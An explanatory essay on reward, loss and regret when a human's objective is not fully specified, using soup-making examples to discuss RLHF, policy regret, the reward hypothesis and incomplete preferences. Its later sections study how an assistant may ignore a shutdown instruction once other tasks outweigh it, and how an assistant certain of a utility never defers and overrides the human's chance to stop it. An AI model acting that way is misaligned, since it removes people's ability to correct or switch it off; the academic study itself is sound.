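# Modelling human-AI cooperation when the human's objective is not fully specified

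## What reward, loss and regret measure

Research on human-AI cooperation studies a person with an objective and an AI system, the assistant, whose job is to serve that objective while acting in the same setting. The assistant may be a robot in a kitchen, a program that suggests films or a language model that edits code. Engineers train and judge such systems by reward, loss and regret. Reward is a number that scores what an agent does in a given situation. Loss measures how far a model's outputs are from target data. Regret is the reward that a stated benchmark would have earned, minus the reward that the agent earned.

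Reward, loss and regret all require someone to specify an objective, by writing the reward function, choosing the target data or naming the benchmark. A person working with an assistant can rarely say what they want completely enough to do this. When the objective is incomplete, agents trained on different measures may act differently, so it helps to know what each one measures.

### Reward and return

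Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, breaks behaviour into steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

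An agent that grabbed the largest immediate reward at every step would often do badly later, so the usual target is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard version, in which later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

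Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over random outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read the discount as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction stops at the next step. Either way, the choice of $\gamma$ is an assumption about the human, since a person who doesn't mind when dinner arrives has a different objective from one who does.

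In a kitchen example with a single decision, the return is just one reward. The human wants either onion soup or tomato soup but has not said which, and $\theta$ denotes this unknown preference. The assistant gives onion a probability of 0.7 and tomato 0.3. Making the right soup earns 10, making the wrong one earns 0, and waiting until the human says which earns 6 in either case. The expected reward is therefore 0.7 × 10 = 7 for onion soup, 3 for tomato soup and 6 for waiting, so an assistant that maximises expected reward makes onion soup. If the probability of onion were between 0.4 and 0.6, the assistant would wait instead.

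### Loss in training

The most common loss for a model that outputs probabilities is cross-entropy. If onion is in fact the right answer with frequency $q$, and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$-\left[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast $p$ equals the true probability $q$. This minimum is above zero unless $q$ is 0 or 1, because even a forecaster who knows $q$ cannot predict every outcome. For $q = 0.7$, it is 0.611 nats.

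In imitation learning, an engineer uses cross-entropy loss to train a policy to give high probability to the actions a human demonstrator took. Suppose the demonstrator is a kitchen helper who hears every order and always makes the right soup, which is onion 70% of the time. The assistant learns from the helper's record but does not hear the orders, so it can copy how often the helper made each soup but cannot match soups to orders. The policy with the lowest possible loss makes onion soup at random 70% of the time and tomato soup the rest, and its expected reward is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. The assistant would earn more by waiting every time. Always making onion soup would earn 7, but its loss on these data is infinite because it gives probability zero to the tomato soups in the record.

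Loss also enters at one remove, when the reward itself comes out of a trained model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write a good reward function. They showed people pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A neural network, the reward model $\hat r$, predicted the answers by the formula

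$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1}) + \exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of a clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. Training lowered the cross-entropy between these predictions and the people's choices. At the same time an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise the sum of predicted rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the change from the older setting plainly: engineers learn the reward function from human preferences, where before the environment fixed it.

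In the experiment, between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks the team tried, and about an hour was enough for new ones such as a backflip. The standard tasks had a true reward function, which the team hid from the agent and used afterwards as a check. The backflip had none, so they could only watch videos and judge whether the agent was doing what they had asked for. They could still get a low loss on the comparisons and a high predicted reward, but neither measured the human's objective.

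A reward model's scores also have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices between two clips of equal length, because the formula uses only differences in score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

### Regret and its benchmarks

Engineers seldom train on regret directly. Its main use is as a yardstick, because a total reward of 600 means little until one knows what was attainable. The simplest benchmark is the best single action in hindsight. For an agent that takes action $a_t$ in round $t$ and faces the reward function $r_t$, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, define external regret over $T$ rounds in a form that, for an exact benchmark, comes to

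$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

Say the soup decision recurs on 100 evenings and the human wants onion on 70 of them. An assistant that always waits earns 600. Always making onion soup would have earned 700, so the external regret is 100. Measured against a helper who knew each evening's order, and would have earned 1,000, the same assistant falls short by 400. An assistant that guessed right on 80 evenings would have an external regret of minus 100. The benchmark is part of the definition, and a regret figure without one says nothing. (With human and assistant both learning, one can also compare them with the best pair of policies, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call assistance regret.)

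Theorists mostly study how regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and they call the learner "no-regret".

External regret has a flaw that matters a good deal for cooperation. It compares the agent's action in each round with another action in that same round and holds fixed everything that came before. A human partner remembers. Suppose that on the first evening the assistant makes tomato soup unasked, the human wanted onion, and the human eats out from then on. Every later evening earns 0 whatever the assistant does. External regret stands at 10 after the first evening and never rises, because by then no action could have earned anything. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as the remedy. If the reward in round $t$ may depend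 on all the actions so far, policy regret, put in terms of reward, is

$$\max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\dots,y) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

The benchmark now plays $y$ from the first round, and the partner reacts to that history. If the assistant had made onion soup from the start and kept the human at the table, it would have earned about 7 an evening, so policy regret grows by about 7 every evening.

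Arora and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can lower external regret by making the alternatives look bad, which would be disturbing in an assistant. If some action always makes the other party respond in a way that causes every option to fail, repeating that action keeps external regret small, but the agent learns nothing about acting well.

Policy regret is harder to keep low than ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against every partner with unlimited memory. Their proof uses a partner who punishes a particular first move in every later round, and the learner cannot know in advance which move that is. If the partner remembers only a fixed number of rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a batch of rounds longer than that memory and learn from the batch average. An algorithm whose ordinary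 regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ then has policy regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$. A record of what happened is not enough to compute policy regret, because it depends on how the human would have behaved if the learner had acted differently. Estimating it requires a model of the human, and errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

### Choosing without a prior

Regret can also guide a decision before it is made, when the agent does not know which objective is the right one. For each possible $\theta$, compare an action with the best action under that $\theta$, and note the largest shortfall. The minimax-regret action is the one whose largest shortfall is smallest:

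$$\arg\min_{a}\;\max_{\theta}\left[\max_{a'} r(a',\theta) - r(a,\theta)\right]$$

In the soup problem the two ways of choosing disagree.

| Action | Reward if the human wants onion | Reward if the human wants tomato | Expected reward | Worst regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make onion soup | 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Make tomato soup | 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

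Onion soup has a higher expected reward than waiting, 7 against 6. But an assistant that minimises its maximum regret would wait, because waiting falls short of the best choice by at most 4, while making either soup could fall short by 10.

In the last column, regret averaged over the probabilities ranks the three actions exactly as expected reward does, with onion first and tomato last. This holds in general because expected regret equals $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\max_{a'} r(a',\theta)]$ minus $\mathbb{E}_\theta[r(a,\theta)]$, and the first term, which is 10 in the kitchen, does not depend on the action $a$. So minimizing average regret over a prior (the probabilities that the agent gives to the objectives beforehand) selects the same action as maximizing expected reward. An engineer who wants to avoid using a prior has to take the worst-case regret instead of the average.

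Because minimax regret ignores how likely each value of $\theta$ is, it can give up a lot of expected reward. If the probability of onion rises to 0.999, the minimax-regret assistant still waits and earns 6, although making onion soup would earn 9.99 on average. Minimax regret also still requires somebody to say which values of $\theta$ are possible and to give the rewards under each of them on a common scale.

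Maximising worst-case reward and minimising worst-case regret lead to the same choice in the table, because the best attainable reward is 10 under both preferences. The choices differ if the tomatoes are poor, so that tomato soup earns only 1 from a human who wants it, and waiting also earns 1. An assistant that maximises worst-case reward then waits, for a guaranteed 1. One that minimises worst-case regret makes onion soup, which falls short of the best attainable reward by at most 1, while waiting could fall short by 9. Worst-case reward gives most weight to situations in which there is little to gain anyway. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) uses minimax regret for this reason, in studying a decision-maker who must form a belief from signals of unknown reliability. Judged by worst-case payoff, she should assume that the signals are worthless and ignore them. Judged by regret,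 ignoring good signals also counts against her, and a single signal moves her belief in a state from one half to three quarters.

Regret is also convenient when the reward comes from a model fitted to comparisons. Such a model leaves an additive constant in the reward undetermined. The constant cancels out of regret, which is a difference of rewards, but remains in worst-case reward.

### When a lower loss leads to a worse action

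Suppose next that the assistant does not know that the probability is 0.7 and must rely on a trained predictor. One predictor gives onion a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.9. The true frequency is still 0.7, so the first predictor is better by the usual standard of machine learning, with an expected cross-entropy of 0.658 against 0.765 for the second. But an assistant that uses the 0.55 forecast values onion soup at 5.5 and waits, for a reward of 6, while one that uses the 0.9 forecast values the soup at 9 and makes it, for an expected reward of 7.

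Squared error ranks the two forecasts in the same order as cross-entropy, with losses of 0.0225 and 0.04. Both losses are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probability. Che and colleagues describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which shows that any proper scoring rule is equivalent to the expected payoff from a collection of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold probability for acting. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while cross-entropy gives a threshold $p$ the weight $1/(p(1-p))$, which is largest for thresholds near 0 or 1.

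A wrong forecast leads to the wrong choice in exactly those decisions whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability. Here the true probability is 0.70, so a forecast of 0.55 affects decisions with thresholds from 0.55 to 0.70, and a forecast of 0.9 affects those with thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90. Across the whole collection of decisions, the 0.55 forecast does less damage. But the human in the kitchen faces only one decision, between waiting and onion soup, and its threshold is 0.6, so only the 0.55 forecast leads to the wrong choice.

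One could design a loss that ranks the predictors correctly. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states the well-known equivalence behind this, that a loss is a proper scoring rule if and only if some utility function induces it. For soup, the loss of a forecast would be minus the reward from the action that the forecast recommends, which on average gives −6 for 0.55 and −7 for 0.9. But to write that loss down, the engineer needs the payoffs 10, 0 and 6, which are the human's objective. An engineer who doesn't know them falls back on a standard loss.

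In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) studied what a forecaster can guarantee to an agent whose payoffs it does not know. In their model, a forecaster gives the probability of rain each day, and an agent with its own utility function takes whatever action is best if the forecast is right. They measure the agent's regret against a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of rain. They show that optimising a single scoring rule cannot guarantee low regret for every possible agent, but calibrated forecasts can. If it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure, every agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of days. In the kitchen example, neither 0.55 nor 0.9 is calibrated if repeated every evening. Calibration is slow to reach, because in the worst case the calibration error over $T$ days grows at least as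 fast as $T^{0.528}$. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define U-calibration error, the largest regret under any bounded scoring rule, and give an algorithm that keeps it to the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

This result is about as favourable as possible for an unspecified objective, and it depends on the forecaster supplying probabilities and the agent, who knows its own utility, acting on them. But an assistant that acts on the human's behalf has to choose the action itself.

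### Four kinds of unspecified objective

The soup problem is an example of the mildest of four cases, in which the objective's form is known and only its parameters are missing. The assistant knows that the right soup earns 10 and the wrong one 0, but doesn't know the value of $\theta$. It can use either expected reward or minimax regret, and anything the human does may be evidence about $\theta$. Assistance games, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, have this structure. The human and the assistant share one reward function, and only the human sees the parameter.

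The problem is worse if the reward function leaves out something the human cares about, such as how much salt goes into the pot. Every calculation in the table can still be done, but the answer may be wrong for every value of $\theta$. More evidence only makes the assistant more confident in one of those values, even though none of them is correct. Christiano and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. They wrote that a simple reward function can roughly capture the intention, but the robot will often satisfy the function without satisfying the person.

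Some objectives fit no reward function of this kind. If one guest wants onion soup and the other wants tomato, the host may want the assistant to choose by tossing a fair coin, so that it favours neither guest. If making onion soup earns $x$ and making tomato soup earns $y$, the coin toss earns $(x+y)/2$ on average. This is never more than the larger of $x$ and $y$, so no choice of these values makes tossing the coin strictly the best policy. Without a reward function that represents the host's wish, we can't compute regret either.

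Finally, the human may not have settled the objective yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. In its model, the user is still learning a true reward function that they have had all along, so the recommender can learn it too, although the user's early choices are misleading. The problem is harder if the user's taste forms along the way. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preference change from round to round, but they fix the whole sequence before the first move, so the assistant cannot affect it. If the assistant's suggestions help form the taste, replaying the interaction from the start with different suggestions, as policy regret requires, may produce a human who wants different films. The definition does not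 specify which of the two sets of preferences to use when scoring the result.

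## Human objectives that no fixed reward function expresses

A host who wants an assistant to toss a coin between onion and tomato soup has a clear objective, yet no pair of rewards for the two soups makes the coin toss the best policy. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is right, a suitable reward function exists even when a person can't write it down; otherwise, no reward function can express some objectives, however much the person says about them.

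*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives five conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. The paper treats a goal as an ordering of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because outcomes may be random, the ordering also covers lotteries over histories. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest observation and action, and the discount may vary with them too. The paper proves that such a reward can order policies as the person does if and only if the person's preferences meet all five conditions. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time.

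### The five conditions

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, she either prefers one or regards them as equally good. Someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near an ageing parent may neither prefer one option nor regard them as equally good. We can distinguish this from indifference by slightly improving one option. If she regarded the two as equally good, an extra 100 euros a month would make her prefer the job, but she still can't rank them.

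A fixed reward function cannot express preferences that form a cycle, because it gives each option a single value. For example, suppose three soups cost 4, 5 and 6 euros, and each is slightly better than the last. A diner chooses the better of two soups when it costs one euro more, but the cheaper one when the difference is two euros. She then prefers the 5-euro soup to the 4-euro soup, the 6-euro soup to the 5-euro soup, and the 4-euro soup to the 6-euro soup. No reward function can give the three soups values that match all three preferences.

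The host's preferences violate the independence condition. Under independence, a person who prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and a third outcome C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C, and the same holds for indifference. The host is indifferent between onion for certain and tomato for certain. Mixing each half and half with tomato gives a coin toss between onion and tomato in the first case and tomato for certain in the second. Independence requires the host to be indifferent between these too, but the host strictly prefers the coin toss because it is fair to both guests.

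Attitudes to risk can break independence too. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite a paradox the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people would take a million for certain over a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance, common to both options, that pays one million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million as well.

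Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be an excellent soup, B an ordinary one, and C a fatal allergic reaction. Suppose a cook would accept no chance of C, however small, for a better soup. Then any lottery with some chance of C is worse than B, and the lottery with no chance of C is A, which is better than B. No lottery is exactly as good as B, so the cook's preferences violate continuity.

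The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, limits how the past can affect preferences about the future. Let $t$ be one step of experience, and let $t \cdot A$ be the history in which $t$ comes first and A follows. In terms of a utility function $u$ over histories, the condition is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr]$$

with the same $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, for every A and B. So an earlier event may shrink the difference between two futures but may not reverse it. A person who prefers onion soup to tomato, but not two evenings running, breaks the condition. Take A to be onion tomorrow, B tomato tomorrow and $t$ onion tonight. On their own, A is better than B. After onion tonight B is better, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be negative.

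When all five conditions hold, utility takes the form $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where $h$ is the rest of the history. This is the standard discounted return, except that the discount can change from step to step.

One might object that psychologists have shown that people don't satisfy such axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that the conditions apply to a person's goal, not to their behaviour in pursuing it, which may contain mistakes. This answer works well for the diner with the three soups, who would probably want to correct her choices if somebody pointed out the cycle. It works less well for the host and the cook, because they would defend their preferences. An assistant that "corrected" those preferences would be serving a different objective.

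### Two meals and two soups

A very small example shows that some tasks have no Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice designs a reward function so that Bob, a learning agent, will carry out a task she has in mind. Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state but doesn't mind which action he takes in which state.

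In kitchen terms, the states are lunch and dinner, the actions are onion and tomato soup, and Alice wants variety within the day. The state records only which meal it is, and each meal follows the other whatever Bob serves. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the rewards of onion and tomato at lunch, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the same at dinner. If Bob serves soup $i$ at every lunch and soup $j$ at every dinner, his first day is worth $x_i + \gamma y_j$ and each later day counts for $\gamma^2$ times the one before, so his return is

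$$V_{ij} = \frac{x_i + \gamma y_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Now add up the returns of the two varied menus, and separately those of the two repetitive menus. Each sum contains every one of the four rewards exactly once, so

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If both varied menus earned more than both repetitive ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. So no choice of the four rewards makes only the varied menus the best.

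A Markov reward lets Bob choose the best action in each state separately. If onion-then-tomato is optimal, onion is a best action at lunch and tomato is a best action at dinner. If tomato-then-onion is optimal as well, tomato is also a best action at lunch and onion at dinner. Either soup is then a best action at either meal, so serving onion twice is optimal too.

Alice could reward only one of the menus she likes, giving 1 for onion at lunch and 1 for tomato at dinner. Bob would then serve a varied menu every day. But if the tomatoes ran out by the evening one day, Alice would want tomato at lunch and onion at dinner. Onion at lunch would still earn 1 and tomato at lunch nothing, so Bob would serve onion twice. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single reward function that works in all of those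 environments.

They consider three definitions of a task. It may be a set of acceptable policies, as in the example. It may be a partial ordering of policies, so that Alice can call some excellent and some terrible and leave others unranked. Or it may be a partial ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions Bob might go through, which allows a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or else a nearer target within twenty. For each definition, they prove that there are combinations of task and environment in which no Markov reward can express the task.

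How much a reward can express also depends on how strictly one reads the first notion. Suppose Alice accepts every menu except tomato twice. If all three acceptable menus must be exactly optimal, no reward works, because any reward that makes them optimal also makes tomato twice optimal. If each acceptable menu need only earn more than every unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for onion and 0 for tomato at both meals is enough. Even on this looser reading, the sums above show that no reward can express the wish for variety.

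Abel and colleagues tested how often this problem arises by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random and not based on what people want, these shares are weak evidence of how often a reward function would fail to express a real person's objective.

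The check uses linear programming to find a suitable reward or establish that none exists, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But Alice must supply the full set of acceptable policies and an exact model of the environment, so the method helps a person who has already specified the objective in some other form.

### Putting history into the state

Alice can easily fix this by adding what Bob served at lunch to the dinner state and giving a reward of 1 for any dinner that differs from lunch. Only the two varied menus are then optimal. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-state task violates their fifth condition, and they credit the idea of enlarging the state to a 2022 follow-up paper by Abel and several co-authors.

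The remedy works for any preferences that meet the first four conditions. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. These differences add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximising their sum maximises utility. But this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Abel and colleagues note that this dependence also makes learning difficult, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that an agent will see hardly any of them twice.

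In practice, an engineer has to decide which parts of the past the state records. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who wants to keep a promise. If the state describes only the present, such as how a kitchen looks now, no reward function defined on it can favour keeping the promise unless an engineer thinks to add the promise to the state. They recommend more compact ways of carrying the relevant history, such as temporal logics, which state conditions on the order of events, and reward machines, which track what stage a task has reached and set the reward by stage. Either can express the promise once someone has mentioned it. If nobody has, the promise is an omitted feature, a problem that arises for every kind of reward.

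Memory doesn't help with the first four conditions either. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself, aiming for a high average total and a low variance. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. An agent without memory can't do that. They class the case as a breach of the fifth condition that a richer state overcomes. A richer state does make this behaviour expressible, but the aim also conflicts with independence. If the penalty is three times the variance, a certain 1 scores 1, a certain 0 scores 0, and an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The person prefers 1 to 0 but would rather have a certain 0 than a coin toss between the two, and a memory of the past doesn't change that ranking.

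### One number or several

David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues made a stronger claim in "Reward is enough" (2021), arguing that maximising reward could account for all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021) that a single number is the wrong kind of reward, and that an agent should receive a vector with one entry for each objective. Their argument has several premises, and some could be true even if others are false.

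Vamplew and colleagues start from the fact that people usually want several things at once. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a kitchen robot's reward might be healthy eating, the user's positive feedback, or the user's endorphin levels. Vamplew and colleagues point out that these can conflict, and that an agent with a single scalar reward must either pursue one of them or combine them. Both groups agree on this, as Silver and colleagues had already written that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

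The dispute is over whether weighting the scores is enough to express what a person wants. Suppose a delicious dinner scores 10 for taste and 0 for health, an austere one scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. Whatever weights the engineer picks, as long as they add up to 1, either the delicious or the austere dinner has a weighted total of at least 5. The compromise always totals 4, so the assistant never makes it, although many people would choose it. A coin toss between the extremes would average 5 on both scores, but each dinner would still be one of the extremes. Vamplew and colleagues cite this as a well-known limit of linear weighting.

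For a single dinner, a scalar reward can favour the compromise by combining the scores in another way. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the compromise earns 4 and the extremes earn 0. This formula can fail when rewards add up over time. A person who wants a balanced week would be happy to alternate delicious and austere dinners, which total 10 for taste and 10 for health over two evenings, while two compromises total 8 for each. But a reward equal to the lower score each evening gives the alternating dinners 0 and the compromises 8. The engineer can fix this by keeping running totals in the state. So the premise rules out fixed linear weights, but not a scalar reward with a non-linear formula and enough memory.

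Limits and absolute priorities are harder to capture. Suppose a diner wants the tastiest soup whose average salt content is at most 5 grams. Soup A scores 5 for taste and has 5 grams of salt, while soup B scores 9 and has 8 grams, so she picks A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether she gets the soup she chose or a plain broth with no taste and no salt. Choosing B then gives an average of 4 grams of salt and a taste score of 4.5, while choosing A gives 2.5 grams and a score of 2.5. Both lotteries are within the limit, so she now prefers the one with B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that objectives with constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

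An absolute priority breaks continuity, as the cook's priority does in the example of the allergic guest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers an assistant that must obey an instruction to shut down whatever else it could achieve. However large the reward for obeying, enough other tasks will outweigh it. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth at most 10, the assistant obeys when it has fewer than ten tasks left, but it gains more by ignoring the instruction when it has eleven tasks worth 110 in total.

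Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility, a list of utilities in order of priority. The assistant first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and compares task value only when options tie. They acknowledge that such priorities are awkward when outcomes are uncertain. Every car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so an assistant that put "do not kill" at the top of the list might refuse to drive out for coffee. A shutdown instruction is easier, because it is clear whether the assistant has obeyed. The scalar alternative, a very large but finite weight, handles the car journey sensibly and fails only over a long enough run of tasks.

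The last premise is that some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options differ in such different kinds of good and bad that the person may find neither better, without finding them equal. *Three Dogmas* gives a milder example, the choice between a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. In both cases the preferences are incomplete, and a reward function cannot express them even with more memory or a more complex formula, because any function that gives each option one number ranks them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 which found that people do have incomplete preferences.

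Silver and his colleagues also argued for a single number on the grounds that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward solves the special cases too, while methods built for several objectives don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the vector is the more general case, because a single number is a vector with one entry. They are right about the mathematics, but an agent with a vector still needs a rule for choosing among trade-offs before it can act. That choice can come later, though, because the agent can learn good policies for many possible trade-offs in advance. A person can then pick one after seeing what each involves, or switch when their priorities change. This is a real advantage when nobody could state the objective at the outset, but only if a person is there to choose.

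A defender of scalar reward can also accept all of this and reply that an approximation is good enough. The critics partly agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call utility functions "at best, *approximate* representations of human preferences", but value their compactness and accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues don't propose giving up reward either, but they ask engineers to know which conditions they impose on a goal when they write it as a reward. Neither position shows how large the error is in a given case. Regret under the approximate reward doesn't measure this error, because it compares the agent with the best policy for that same reward.

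### When neither option is better

If completeness fails, we need another way to write preferences down. The usual one is a set of utility functions $u_1, \dots, u_d$, all of which belong to the same person. One option counts as better than another only if all the functions agree:

$$x \succ y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u_k(x) > u_k(y)\ \text{for every } k$$

Take one utility for taste and one for health, with scores as in the first two columns of the table.

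| Soup | Taste | Health | Total with weight 0.6 on taste | Total with weight 0.4 on taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Tomato | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Onion soup tastes better and tomato soup is healthier, so neither is better overall. They are not equally good either, because a slightly improved onion soup, scoring 8.5 for taste and 3.5 for health, beats the original onion soup on both counts and still isn't better than tomato overall. An assistant that maximises a single reward has to weight taste against health. It makes onion soup if the weight on taste is 0.6 and tomato soup if it is 0.4. The human's preferences don't favour either weight, so the choice of soup is made by whoever set the weight.

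In the earlier kitchen example, the human knew which soup she wanted but the assistant did not, and waiting for her answer was worth 6. Here the human can reply truthfully that she has no ranking. An assistant that treated taste and health as rival hypotheses about her, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, would calculate the same totals as in the table and make onion soup. As it collected more of her choices, it might also grow more confident in one hypothesis, even though both are true of her.

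With three or more options, the choice can depend on how one uses the set of utilities. Benavoli and colleagues consider two rules. One keeps every option that no other option beats on every utility. The other keeps only options that come top on at least one utility. The first rule keeps the delicious, austere and compromise dinners, while the second drops the compromise. A person could reasonably want either rule, so even a full list of someone's utilities doesn't completely specify the objective.

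Most systems that learn from human comparisons don't allow for incomplete preferences, because the annotator sees two answers and has to pick one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences in their place, which risks reducing complex ideas to binary choices. Its sample comes from papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human feedback or on helpful and harmless assistants, so the finding best describes that line of research, but that research also produces most of the comparison data.

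Benavoli and colleagues show that a person with two utilities, when forced to choose, can look like someone with a single utility who makes random errors. They assume that she combines the two utilities using a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. The apparent errors are largest when the two utilities favour different options. Suppose her weight on taste averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. By their formula, she picks onion soup over tomato about 67% of the time. An assistant that assumes one utility would conclude that onion is better for her by 0.3 (5.75 against 5.45) and that she chooses wrongly about one time in three.

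This matters for whether the assistant leaves decisions to her. In their model, a version of the assistance game, the assistant has a proposal that would replace the status quo. It can carry out the proposal at once, do nothing, or defer, which means that the human either lets the proposal go ahead or switches the assistant off. For a human with a single utility, Benavoli and colleagues prove the following:

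- If the human always picks the better option, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is always optimal for an assistant that is uncertain of her utility.
- If the human sometimes errs and the assistant has no uncertainty about her utility, deferring is never optimal.
- If the human sometimes errs and the assistant is uncertain, the answer depends on how large the errors and the uncertainty are.

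The two results can be combined by taking onion soup as the proposal and tomato as the status quo. An assistant that is certain of the averaged utility expects 5.75 from making onion soup but only about 5.65 from deferring, because it thinks she will wrongly stop it one time in three. So it goes ahead without her, although she has made no mistake. In 1,000 simulated interactions with noisy preference data, Benavoli and colleagues found that an assistant with only a single best estimate of the utility never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

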